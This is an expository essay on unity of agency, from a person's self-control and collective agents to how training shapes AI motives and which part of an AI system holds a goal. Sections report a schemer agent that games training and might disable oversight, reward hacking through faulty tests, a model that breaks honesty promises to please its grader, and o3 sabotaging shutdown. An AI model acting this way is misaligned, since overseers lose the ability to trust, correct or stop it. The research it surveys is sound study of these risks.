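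Stein and Madden tested the effect of combining choices on 252 adults, who chose between imaginary totals of $500 and a more delayed $1,000. Each total was split into one, three or nine instalments, and a single choice applied to all of them. The typical participant would accept a delay of about 266 days for the larger amount with one payment, 443 days with three instalments and 715 days with nine. The average results were close to the formula's predictions, though individuals differed widely. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, found a similar effect in 302 smokers, and it was stronger for losses than for gains.

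In these experiments the researchers tied the payments together, whereas Ruth has to do it herself by treating each choice as a precedent. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, describes two studies that come closer to her situation. Some participants could choose afresh each time, but the experimenters suggested that their first choice would usually predict the later ones. These participants became more willing to wait, though less so than people whose first choice was binding. Stein and Madden add that in one of the two studies the suggestion had a significant effect for food but not for money. Seeing a choice as a precedent therefore seems to help, but less than being bound by it.

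A review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* objects that hyperbolic discounting describes inconsistency over time. But Ruth may also be in conflict at a single moment, pouring the wine while thinking that she shouldn't. Ainslie's account could partly answer this objection. At the moment of choice, $500 beats $477.33 if Ruth considers one payment, and $1,024.18 beats $895.40 if she considers the series. She could feel torn because she can simultaneously see the same glass of wine on its own and as part of a series.

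### Reading an aim into oneself

Plans and bargains start from aims that a person already has. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2022) suggests that people may get many of their aims by interpreting their own past behaviour. In his hypothesis, built-in tendencies first produce a mixture of behaviour. The person then in effect asks what a coherent agent would have been trying to achieve by behaving that way, and adopts the answer as a goal. The goal changes later behaviour, which the person interprets in turn. People may also derive goals from the behaviour of parents and leaders in this way.

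If this is right, the unity starts as a fiction and becomes real because the person acts on it. In the terms used here, the process turns tendencies into motives. It could also explain how people come to want to stay alive even if genes can't specify the concept of death. Death resembles an extreme version of pain, illness, being trapped and getting lost. A child who looked for one aim behind avoiding all of these might arrive at staying alive, and then pursue that aim in situations that trigger none of the original reactions.

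The idea resembles the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, in which people learn their own attitudes partly by observing what they do. Benson-Tilsen cites the finding that people are much more willing to put a large, ugly sign in their front garden if they have already agreed to display a small one with a similar message. They may conclude from taking a first step towards an aim that the aim matters to them. But he also mentions evidence that a good deed sometimes makes people feel entitled to act against the same purpose.

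He himself has serious doubts about the hypothesis, and asks whether it can yield testable predictions at all. Infants pay special attention to snakes, and a child might later interpret this attention as a sign that snakes are dangerous. But infants also pay special attention to faces, and most people don't conclude that faces are dangerous. Any behaviour fits many possible aims, so until someone says how people choose among them, the hypothesis can explain almost any outcome.

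He does suggest how to separate it from signalling, since someone who has really adopted a value should act on it even when nobody is watching. But habit could produce the same behaviour. A better experiment would keep people's past behaviour the same and change their interpretation of it. Researchers could ask volunteers at a community garden to keep diaries, then use the diaries to persuade half of them, chosen at random, that they come for the plants and the other half that they come for the company. Months later, with no one observing, each volunteer could choose between a packet of rare seeds and an invitation to a choir. The hypothesis would gain support if the two groups chose differently, because neither option repeats what the volunteers did before. If the groups differed only in how they described themselves, the new interpretation would not have changed their motives.

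### Predicting the whole as one agent

Korsgaard, Frankfurt and Bratman all describe something that happens inside a person. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) don't require any particular internal process. They count a group as one agent when a simpler causal model, containing a single rational agent, correctly predicts what the group will do under interventions. This applies causal abstraction to agents. "Rational" here usually means that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, given how everything else behaves. They also define a non-trivial agent as one whose conduct changes in response to some change elsewhere, because an object that never responds, such as a doorstop, could otherwise count as a rational agent with no preference between outcomes.

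The main example is a common reinforcement learning design called *actor-critic*. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and aims to keep its errors small. The actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither part aims at reward. The critic meets its aim equally well by accurately predicting failure or success, and the actor responds only to the critic's predictions.

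Suppose moving left leads to state B 30 per cent of the time and to state A otherwise, while moving right leads to B 80 per cent of the time. Reward follows with a probability of 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B. An accurate critic predicts 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41 for left and 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76 for right, so the actor goes right. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the critic's predictions become 0.69 for left and 0.34 for right, and the actor goes left. A single agent that maximised reward would also go right in the first case and left in the second. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step problem of this kind, such an agent is a valid abstraction of the actor and critic under any change to the rewards or to where actions lead.

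The proof assumes that the critic has already adjusted to each change. The simpler model also has no critic, so it doesn't cover interventions on the critic. If someone froze the critic's predictions before swapping the rewards, the actor would keep going right, and the reward-maximiser model would predict its behaviour wrongly. So whether the actor and critic are one agent or two parts depends on the intervention.

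Two agents that share a goal may still fail to act as one. Suppose two partners each press button 0 or button 1. Each receives a reward of 1 if both press 0, a reward of 2 if both press 1, and nothing otherwise. If both are pressing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both hands would press 1 with each. The partners would do the same if each chose assuming the other would adapt, so whether they form one agent depends on how they reason as well as on what they want.

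Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point and was harmed by the world's total. The researchers reduced citizens' liking for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in the aims of five imaginary single agents, one for each country. They compared the predicted pollution with what the citizens' votes produced in 500 new cases. As a baseline, they used the prediction that pollution would stay at its level from before any change.

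| How each country decides | Error of the single-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The result for honest reports is mainly a check on the method, because that procedure adds up citizens' utilities and the total has the same form as the utility the researchers gave each country. The median vote is more informative, since nobody had built a single national aim into it. With a random dictator, each result is some citizen's rational choice, but the citizen changes with each draw. Part of this error is unavoidable, because no model of the country could predict the draw. The random ballot in Richard Ngo's proposal is unpredictable in the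 same way, unless the parts have agreed on a compromise beforehand.

### Parts and wholes of the same kind

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, also asks whether treating a group as an agent helps predict its behavior, but he wants a theory that does more than identify such groups. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a conversation with the AI model Claude, he asks for mathematics in which parts and wholes are the same kind of object. A theory in which agents vote to produce a contract would fail, because a contract isn't an agent and can't become a member of something larger. The theory should also represent goals and beliefs, and describe conflict between levels, as when a company tries to make its employees more loyal or gains power at their expense. Kulveit would eventually like it to express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He tries to get his own motives to cooperate,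 and thinks some people instead run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of theirs.

The pooling model of Lee and colleagues meets the first demand because it represents both the parts and the whole as sets of probabilities. Jørgensen and colleagues also meet it, since they use the same definition of an agent for a citizen and a country. Neither group has yet shown how a whole might try to change what its parts want.

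A commenter on Kulveit's essay offered a small model of how agency can exist at one level and not another, in which two players each act with intent but the pair does not. Each player chooses heads, tails or the toss of a coin. Each may have a good reason to toss if she thinks the other could otherwise predict her choice. But two tosses could never be the single best choice for one agent controlling both players, because whatever that agent wanted, some definite choice of heads or tails for each player would do at least as well.

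### Ruth's second glass

If a craving overcame Ruth on Thursday, Korsgaard would call the act defective because a force in her produced it, rather than Ruth as a whole. Frankfurt would say the craving wasn't fully hers if she didn't want it to move her. Ainslie would disagree with both, and say that Ruth's interest in wine at dinner is as much hers as her interest in work at breakfast. On his view, the interest in wine won on Thursday because the bargain between the two interests failed.

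The verdicts change if Ruth's judgement shifted and she approved of the second glass as she poured it. Frankfurt would then have to count the desire as hers if she was wholehearted about it, and Korsgaard might accept the act if Ruth could endorse the same choice on other such evenings. Bratman could still find fault, since she dropped her plan without new information and regretted it by eleven o'clock. On Benson-Tilsen's hypothesis, much depends on how she interprets the evening on Friday. If she concludes that she cares more about long dinners than about work, and begins arranging her week accordingly, she may become more unified by giving up the resolution than she was while struggling to keep it.

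To apply Jørgensen and colleagues' criterion, we would need to see how Ruth responds to changes, such as an offer at breakfast to lock up the wine for a small fee and another at dinner to unlock it for a fee. If she would pay both times, no model of her as a single agent with a fixed ranking of evenings would predict both choices, and a model with one agent for the morning and another for dinner would do better. A single-agent model could fit both choices if the ranking varied with the hour, but if the ranking could vary freely, the model would fit almost anything she did. If she would refuse to pay for the lock even at breakfast, a model of one agent who likes two glasses might predict her very well. She would then count as a single agent by this criterion even though her resolution had no effect on what she did, whereas Bratman would doubt that she had ever formed a plan.

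## Tracing an AI system's motives to its stages of training

Developers can investigate where a language model's motives came from by training it again with one thing changed, but nobody can raise Ruth again to find out where her liking for wine came from. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. In *pretraining*, the first stage, it learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. In *post-training*, developers shape its behavior with examples of good answers, comparisons between answers, and rewards. The prompt also affects what the model does. If a model flatters its users, for example, the tendency might come from the people whose writing it learned to predict, from raters who preferred flattering answers, or from a prompt that asks it to be encouraging.

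### Training as evolution and training as learning

Some writers compare training with natural selection. Both processes repeatedly change a system according to its results, and neither necessarily produces a system that pursues what was selected for. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people want food, company and sex, and many use contraception. A model trained for high reward might likewise come to pursue something that only accompanied reward during training.

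The analogy between evolution and training fails because selection acts on genes, which build a brain that still has to learn most of what it knows, while training acts directly on the connections that produce behaviour. Turner's argument that genes can't locate a learned concept therefore doesn't apply to training, which can strengthen a concept wherever in the network it has formed. Selection also depends on chance variation among many individuals, whereas the usual training method calculates how a small change to each connection in a single network would alter the result.

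Shard theory instead compares training with learning during a life, and some findings about animals do carry over. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 96 simulated agents to find one coloured shape in a maze and then another. They then recorded which object each agent went to when offered a pair. Agents still favoured features of the first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Similarly, once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change an agent's final preferences.

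But a baby starts with built-in rewards and a body that needs things, whereas a language model starts with random connections and in pretraining learns only to predict what people wrote. Its developers choose the later rewards and can change them during training. Treating pretraining as the model's evolution and post-training as its lifetime doesn't help much either, because natural selection favoured brains that worked well after they had learned, while ordinary pretraining isn't optimised for how the model will turn out after post-training.

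### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, who work on AI safety, set out a model that needs neither analogy. They call any computation inside an AI that influences its actions a "cognitive pattern". A pattern gains influence when it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. They say a pattern has a motivation for an outcome if it favours actions it predicts will lead to that outcome. Like Dennett, they use such descriptions to predict behaviour and don't claim the network contains a separate part for each motive.

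Their main example is an agent that writes code. Its reward on each task is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network trained to judge answers. Training strengthens the patterns responsible for high reward, so these still have influence when the developers deploy the agent, meaning that they put it to use. A simplified version of the causal graph looks like this:

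```
           /--> tests passed -------\
actions --<                          >--> reward
           \--> reward-model score -/       |

v
                                 influence in deployment

|

v
                                   long-term power

|

v
                                   distant outcomes
```

Suppose a task has ten tests worth one point each, and two of them are faulty and pass only if the result is wrong. The reward model can add as many as 5 more points, so the highest possible reward is 15. Three agents with very different motives might all earn it.

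One agent seeks reward, which is the immediate cause of its selection. It works out what will earn a reward of 15 and does that.

Another agent wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in the distant future. It doesn't care about the task, but it expects to make more paperclips if its present aim survives training and the developers deploy it, so it also earns 15. Mallen and Shlegeris call this agent a schemer because what it wants is a later effect of being selected.

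The last agent has several narrower motives. It wants tests to pass and its code to please a reviewer, in about the right proportions, and it may have no concept of reward.

An agent that wants to write correct code, as its developers intended, would refuse to satisfy the two faulty tests and earn at most 13. A flawed reward therefore selects against the intended motive. A motive can also fit training because the thing the agent wants has a cause in common with reward. For example, an agent that wants a high number in the log file will do well as long as it can raise that number only by writing code that scores well. If it learns to edit the file, it may get the number without the reward, and training will stop favouring this motive.

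The three agents write the same code in training, so the developers could not tell which one they had, even from a complete record of what it did there. The agents' behavior would differ only in new situations. The schemer might try to disable oversight once it could succeed, while the reward-seeker might go on pleasing whoever scores it. The patchwork might behave much as before, or do something nobody expected on an unfamiliar task.

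The three may differ in likelihood even if they fit the reward equally well. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to evidence that updates a starting probability. Some behaviours that would get more reward may also never come up in training. Schemers might be more likely because they could have many different distant aims, though one reader objected that the number of aims means little without knowing which ones networks tend to learn. Schemers also need extra reasoning to get from a distant aim to the present task. A patchwork needs less reasoning but may do badly on new kinds of task.

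Developers also select which agents to keep. To test an agent, they might credibly offer it a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, but a schemer that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse. If developers discard every agent that fails, they may be left with a higher proportion of competent schemers.

In a 2026 clarification, Mallen stressed that AIs that behave similarly in training can behave very differently later. An agent that cheats on tests out of a general desire for reward might find new and more dangerous ways to get it, whereas one with a few narrow cheating habits probably wouldn't. He also regretted not saying more about what the model omits. An AI may revise its aims by reflecting on them, or acquire new ones from other AIs, as people do through culture. He thought reflection might turn out to be the main cause of an AI's motives.

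### When reward-seeking would spread

A toy model from 2026 makes part of this more exact. Suppose that on a given task the agent reasons about reward with probability p. Its expected reward is a when it does this and b when it relies on ordinary skill, so overall it can expect

R = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If training adjusts the log-odds of p and of b to increase R, the push on p is proportional to p(1 − p)(a − b), and the push on b is proportional to (1 − p)b(1 − b). If p is 0.01, a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, the push on p is about 0.002 and the push on b is about 0.24, which is about 120 times as strong. With only one kind of task, the agent will probably improve its ordinary skill until reasoning about reward no longer gives it an advantage.

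The result can change if there are many kinds of task, and the habit of reasoning about reward carries over between them while ordinary skills don't. The pushes on p from the different tasks then add up. With 120 such tasks, their total would initially be as strong as the push on each separate skill. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for training to favor it over the separate skills. This depends on simplifying assumptions, including that every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and that effects from different tasks add together.

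### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a motive can't be read from conduct in training, researchers can try to separate things that training kept together. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities training run with no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, one on invented documents in which the automated grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents that reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

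A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A model that followed its developers' wishes should have changed in the opposite direction. The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, which is evidence against a patchwork with no concept of reward, at least on this task. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, and the test can't distinguish these motives because both would produce this result.

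### Crossing base models with fine-tuning data

The o3 experiment compares points within one run, so it can't show how much the result depended on the earlier pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the two stages by swapping the instruction sets used to fine-tune two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on its usual set and, separately, on the other's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 12 models, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as changing an answer because of an irrelevant number in the question.

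They then asked whether models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instructions. Their measure of clustering runs from −1 to 1, with higher scores for tighter, better-separated groups. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instructions 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Fully fine-tuned versions of two other models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, showed the same pattern.

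Pretraining therefore seems to have mattered more, but 0.104 is still a low score. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here covers more than the text they learned from. The title's metaphor of planting is also slightly misleading. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored only 0.04 and T5 only −0.03 before fine-tuning. After each had its usual fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 0.50. Most of the models with exchanged instructions kept the direction of their base model, so pretraining seems to have influenced the bias's direction, but the bias became substantial only with fine-tuning.

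### Changing the pretraining text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and varied only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. Invented documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text for the other two, and showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other. Each model then chose between an acceptable action and a "misaligned" one, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

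| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, questions used to write the documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good conduct | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had the same post-training. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, while the model trained on extra documents about good conduct chose it 9 per cent of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about bad conduct now did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may have made it easier for post-training to target.

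OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up this work and found that, in most settings, documents about misaligned AI improved models' behavior as much as documents about aligned AI. This makes it less likely that models simply imitate the AIs they read about. The documents may instead make the relevant concepts easier for later training to use.

The timing of such text can matter as well as its content. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments from a persona with stated values to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. One model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only near the end. After identical post-training, the first model made risky choices in moral dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often than the second. In smaller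 models trained on less text, the gap was only about 4 points.

The advantage in the dilemmas appeared only if the post-training examples were written in the manner of the same persona. With ordinary examples, the early model's values had little effect on these choices. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones at helping a model resist users who try to trick it into harmful answers. Tice and colleagues also found that documents added in the last 1 per cent of training before post-training did nearly as well as documents spread throughout it. The earliest text therefore does not always matter most.

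Minder and colleagues also traced one habit directly to pretraining. They removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the persona's written values, then gave the model prompts relevant to that article. The early model still cited the missing articles at 21 per cent of its usual rate on average, while a model that hadn't been trained on them in pretraining never cited them.

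### What post-training and the prompt change

Other experiments hold the earlier training fixed and vary what follows. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding good conduct in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of tests, including in areas the training did not cover. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that newer pretrained Qwen models match people's behaviour in psychology experiments more closely than older ones, but that post-training makes models behave less like people in every area tested.

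Researchers disagree about which part of post-training most affects a model's values and traits. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that fine-tuning on example answers generally sets the values a model expresses, and that later training on comparisons between answers rarely changes them. But in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found that training on comparisons did most to suppress malicious traits. They also found patterns of internal activity that make a model act out a trait when artificially strengthened. These patterns formed within the first 0.22 per cent of OLMo-3's pretraining and still had this effect on the finished model, so post-training hadn't erased them, though the finished model may not use them in its ordinary behaviour.

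Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, give one reason why such results might differ. They trained models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and varied the mixture of answers. When a model already leaned to one side, a second round of training on a balanced mixture of examples brought it back to about the middle, but balanced training on comparisons left it close to where it had started.

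They also found that models with the same political leaning could differ in how easily it changed. Some leaned Democratic from the first stage of training, while others leaned Republican at first and changed later. When the researchers scaled down the changes made by the last stage, the first group switched about 1 per cent of their Democratic answers and the second group switched 59 per cent. The pattern reversed when a prompt told the models to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. The first group then switched 14 per cent and the second group 2 per cent. So we can't tell from a model's present answers, or from its resistance to a prompt, how easily further changes to its connections would alter its leaning.

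Some prompts can also hide tendencies that training has left in a model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Corrective training reduced the bad behavior in standard tests, but the behavior persisted under a prompt about coding, even in the models that received the most corrective training. Anyone who used only the standard tests would have concluded that post-training had removed the tendency.

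### Whether each stage has a share

Tracing a disposition to its source is easier in AI systems than in animals. Researchers can copy a half-trained model exactly and train the copies on different data. They can also search all of a model's training data. With an isolated chick, by contrast, Lehrman could always point to some experience it might have had inside the egg. But each of the four models trained by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so the team couldn't repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance. Outsiders can't rerun the training of a commercial model if the company keeps the data secret.

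Even with unlimited reruns, we couldn't divide a motive into shares from each stage of training, because the stages interact, as genes and surroundings do. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, showed this with a small model and an artificial language in which every task had two acceptable kinds of answer, one of them labelled misaligned. They varied the proportion of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5 to 100 per cent. They then trained the model to give the other kind, and finally fine-tuned it on misaligned answers in one subject. On the easiest task, the misalignment spread to other subjects at a rate between 15 and 18 per cent whatever the pretraining mixture. On the hardest task, the rate rose from about 7 to 15 per cent as the proportion increased. The same change in pretraining therefore changed the rate by about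 8 percentage points on one task and at most 3 on the other.

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, extra documents about bad conduct made the model behave worse than the ordinary one before post-training but better afterwards. A percentage for pretraining's share of the final conduct couldn't express both results. The developers can still say that extra documents about good conduct greatly reduced misaligned choices with that post-training and that prompt. With different post-training, the same documents might have made a larger difference or none.

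## When a goal can be attributed to a whole AI system

A developer who has traced a motive to its stages of training still has to decide what has the motive. When people say that "the AI" wanted to finish a task or please a user, they could mean the trained network, whose weights (the strengths of its connections) may serve millions of users at once. They could also mean a persona that the network adopts, one running conversation, or a product made of a model, a memory, tools and perhaps other models. A goal might belong to only one of these.

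### What the goal would belong to

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets an AI agent improve its internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap models to examine the router. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in this arrangement has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The original agent and its copies began with the same weights, but each had its own task and memory, and the small models no longer exist. It is hard to say whether the household dealt with one agent, eighteen or dozens.

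Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals, treating components as one agent if they act together to bring about a fairly coherent set of aims, even if the components come from different companies. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the blame, and the law has to treat them as one.

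The same question affects how an AI might react to being switched off. Closing one conversation does little harm to a goal that all of a network's conversations share, because the others carry on, but it ends the pursuit of a goal that only that conversation has. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the prompt told it to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt added that the computer held their only copy and they would never run again.

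Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. They may be right, but the dramatic phrase "you will never run again" could also have led the models to imitate the many stories in their training data in which a threatened machine fights back. A better test would mention the copies in neutral language and vary whether any of them had the same task. If a model resisted only when no copy could finish its task, its goal would seem to be to get the task done, whichever copy did it.

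There may be no single right unit to attribute a goal to. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, including representing the world, having goals, planning, learning from results and acting without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and responds to dust has some of them to a low degree. They also note that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. A single conversation, taken as the unit, might therefore show good planning but retain nothing learned, while the product around it has a memory that lasts for months. The right unit can also depend on what someone changes, as it did for the actor and critic that Jørgensen and colleagues studied.

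People's judgements depend partly on how the system is described. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants a story in which a user tells an AI to make money and the AI decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. Some read about a single AI system, and others about a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses.

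| Party | Rating with one AI system | Rating with two components |
|---|---:|---:|
| User | 50.9 | 25.0 |
| Whole AI system | 79.5 | – |
| Language model | – | 68.7 |
| Agentic tool | – | 78.4 |

The user gave the same instruction in both versions, but the user's rating fell by half. Carro and Lagnado also report that people rated the AI as less causal when it was split into two parts. But this compares the whole system's 79.5 with the language model's 68.7, and the tool scored almost as high as the whole system. The two versions also came from separate studies, and participants in the later one were about eight years older on average. When the user had explicitly ordered the hacking, dividing the AI made little difference. These ratings are about causality, not goals, but they are a reason to be wary of any intuition that "the AI" wanted the money if that intuition depends on how many parts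 someone divides the system into.

### Four accounts of one assistant

Suppose an AI assistant praises a weak business plan. Someone might explain this, and much of its other behavior, by a single goal, such as winning the user's approval. If that explanation is right, we would expect the assistant to change its method when praise stops working. For example, if a user makes it clear that she only trusts harsh reviewers, the assistant would become harsh, even about a good plan.

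An AI system's behavior might come from several tendencies, each tied to a context, rather than from a single goal. These tendencies would resemble Pope and Turner's shards, or the narrow motives of the coding agent in Mallen and Shlegeris's model. The system might praise business plans, grade mathematics strictly and argue with users about grammar. No single aim would predict all three, and a user who asked for harsh feedback might get it on one subject but not another.

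A third account attributes the goal to the persona. The network has learned to write as many characters, and the wish for approval belongs to the eager assistant it is currently writing as. The network itself might have no such wish, just as an actor who plays Macbeth need not want the Scottish throne. If this account is right, changing the character should change many habits together, including some that nobody trained.

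Others regard all talk of goals as a predictive stance. On this view, saying that the assistant wants approval means only that this description predicts its behaviour well, and there is no further fact about what the assistant really wants. The view does not compete directly with the other accounts, since any of them might turn out to predict best. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) defend a strict version in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that a measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

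### A measure based on prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. In their example, a mouse stands between two places, one of which holds cheese. It can tell where the cheese is, and it goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a decision and an outcome that it might be aimed at. Here the decision is which way to go and the outcome is getting the cheese, worth +1 if the mouse gets it and −1 if it doesn't.
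2. For every level of success the mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This assumes nothing about the mouse except its aim and how well it pursues it. With two directions, each such behaviour is just a fixed probability of going towards the cheese.
3. Pick the behaviour that best predicts the real mouse, which is the one with a probability of 0.8.
4. Score the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, and subtract the score for a coin toss.

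The prediction scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing by coin toss scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two directions. So would a mouse that always avoided the cheese, because the cheese's location would predict its movements just as well. A mouse that moved at random would have a goal-directedness of 0.

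The same behaviour can fit more than one goal, and the measure may give a higher score to a goal that nobody intended. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach a goal region beside a cliff, and enlarged the region from one square to four. As the task became easier, the best possible agent scored lower for the intended goal, because more ways of behaving would have achieved it. But the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it still scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching those squares.

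They also proved that if an agent can affect next week's profits only through tomorrow's sales, it will score at least as highly for tomorrow's sales as for next week's profits. An observer can therefore find signs of a distant goal without waiting for the outcome, but may mistake an intermediate step for the goal itself.

The score also depends on which outcomes the observer measures. If the outcome is the agent's own actions, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because we can suppose that it wants to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. The observer has to pick something the text affects, such as whether a program runs. The score may be misleadingly low if the model's real goal concerns something the observer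 didn't measure.

Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether cream cheese would do. Nobody can list every possible description of a goal, but an experimenter can often decide between two. Replacing the cheese with bread would help to show whether the mouse wants cheese or food. Similarly, a developer who needs to know whether an assistant seeks approval or accuracy can ignore other descriptions of its goal.

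The example of two competing mice is harder to interpret. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be a poor judge of smells or it may be bluffing, and the other mouse's best move depends on which is true. An observer has to work out what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. The same problem would arise with AI agents that compete or negotiate.

An agent may also be wrong about its surroundings. A model that moves away from an exit may not have the goal of leaving, or it may have the exit's location wrong. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that such errors strictly limit what anyone can infer about an agent's goals from its behaviour.

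### Tests of whether models pursue the goal they are given

A model that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these by first testing how well each model could do the parts of a task. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each reading was typically wrong by about 10 per cent. The researchers had already tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only job, so they could calculate how good a tower it was able to build. They defined

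goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

For example, random pairs of blocks might average 15 cm, while the model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, its score is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. A less capable model can still score 1 if it does as well as its ability allows.

Everitt and colleagues ran eight models 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first stage of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks,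 which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks goals, because the test covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. The tested models are much weaker than Claude Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

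Arghal and colleagues tested directly whether other tendencies competed with a model's pursuit of a goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time, with the whole grid in view. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just following habits such as "go right". It also succeeded in every run when it had to fetch a key to open a door.

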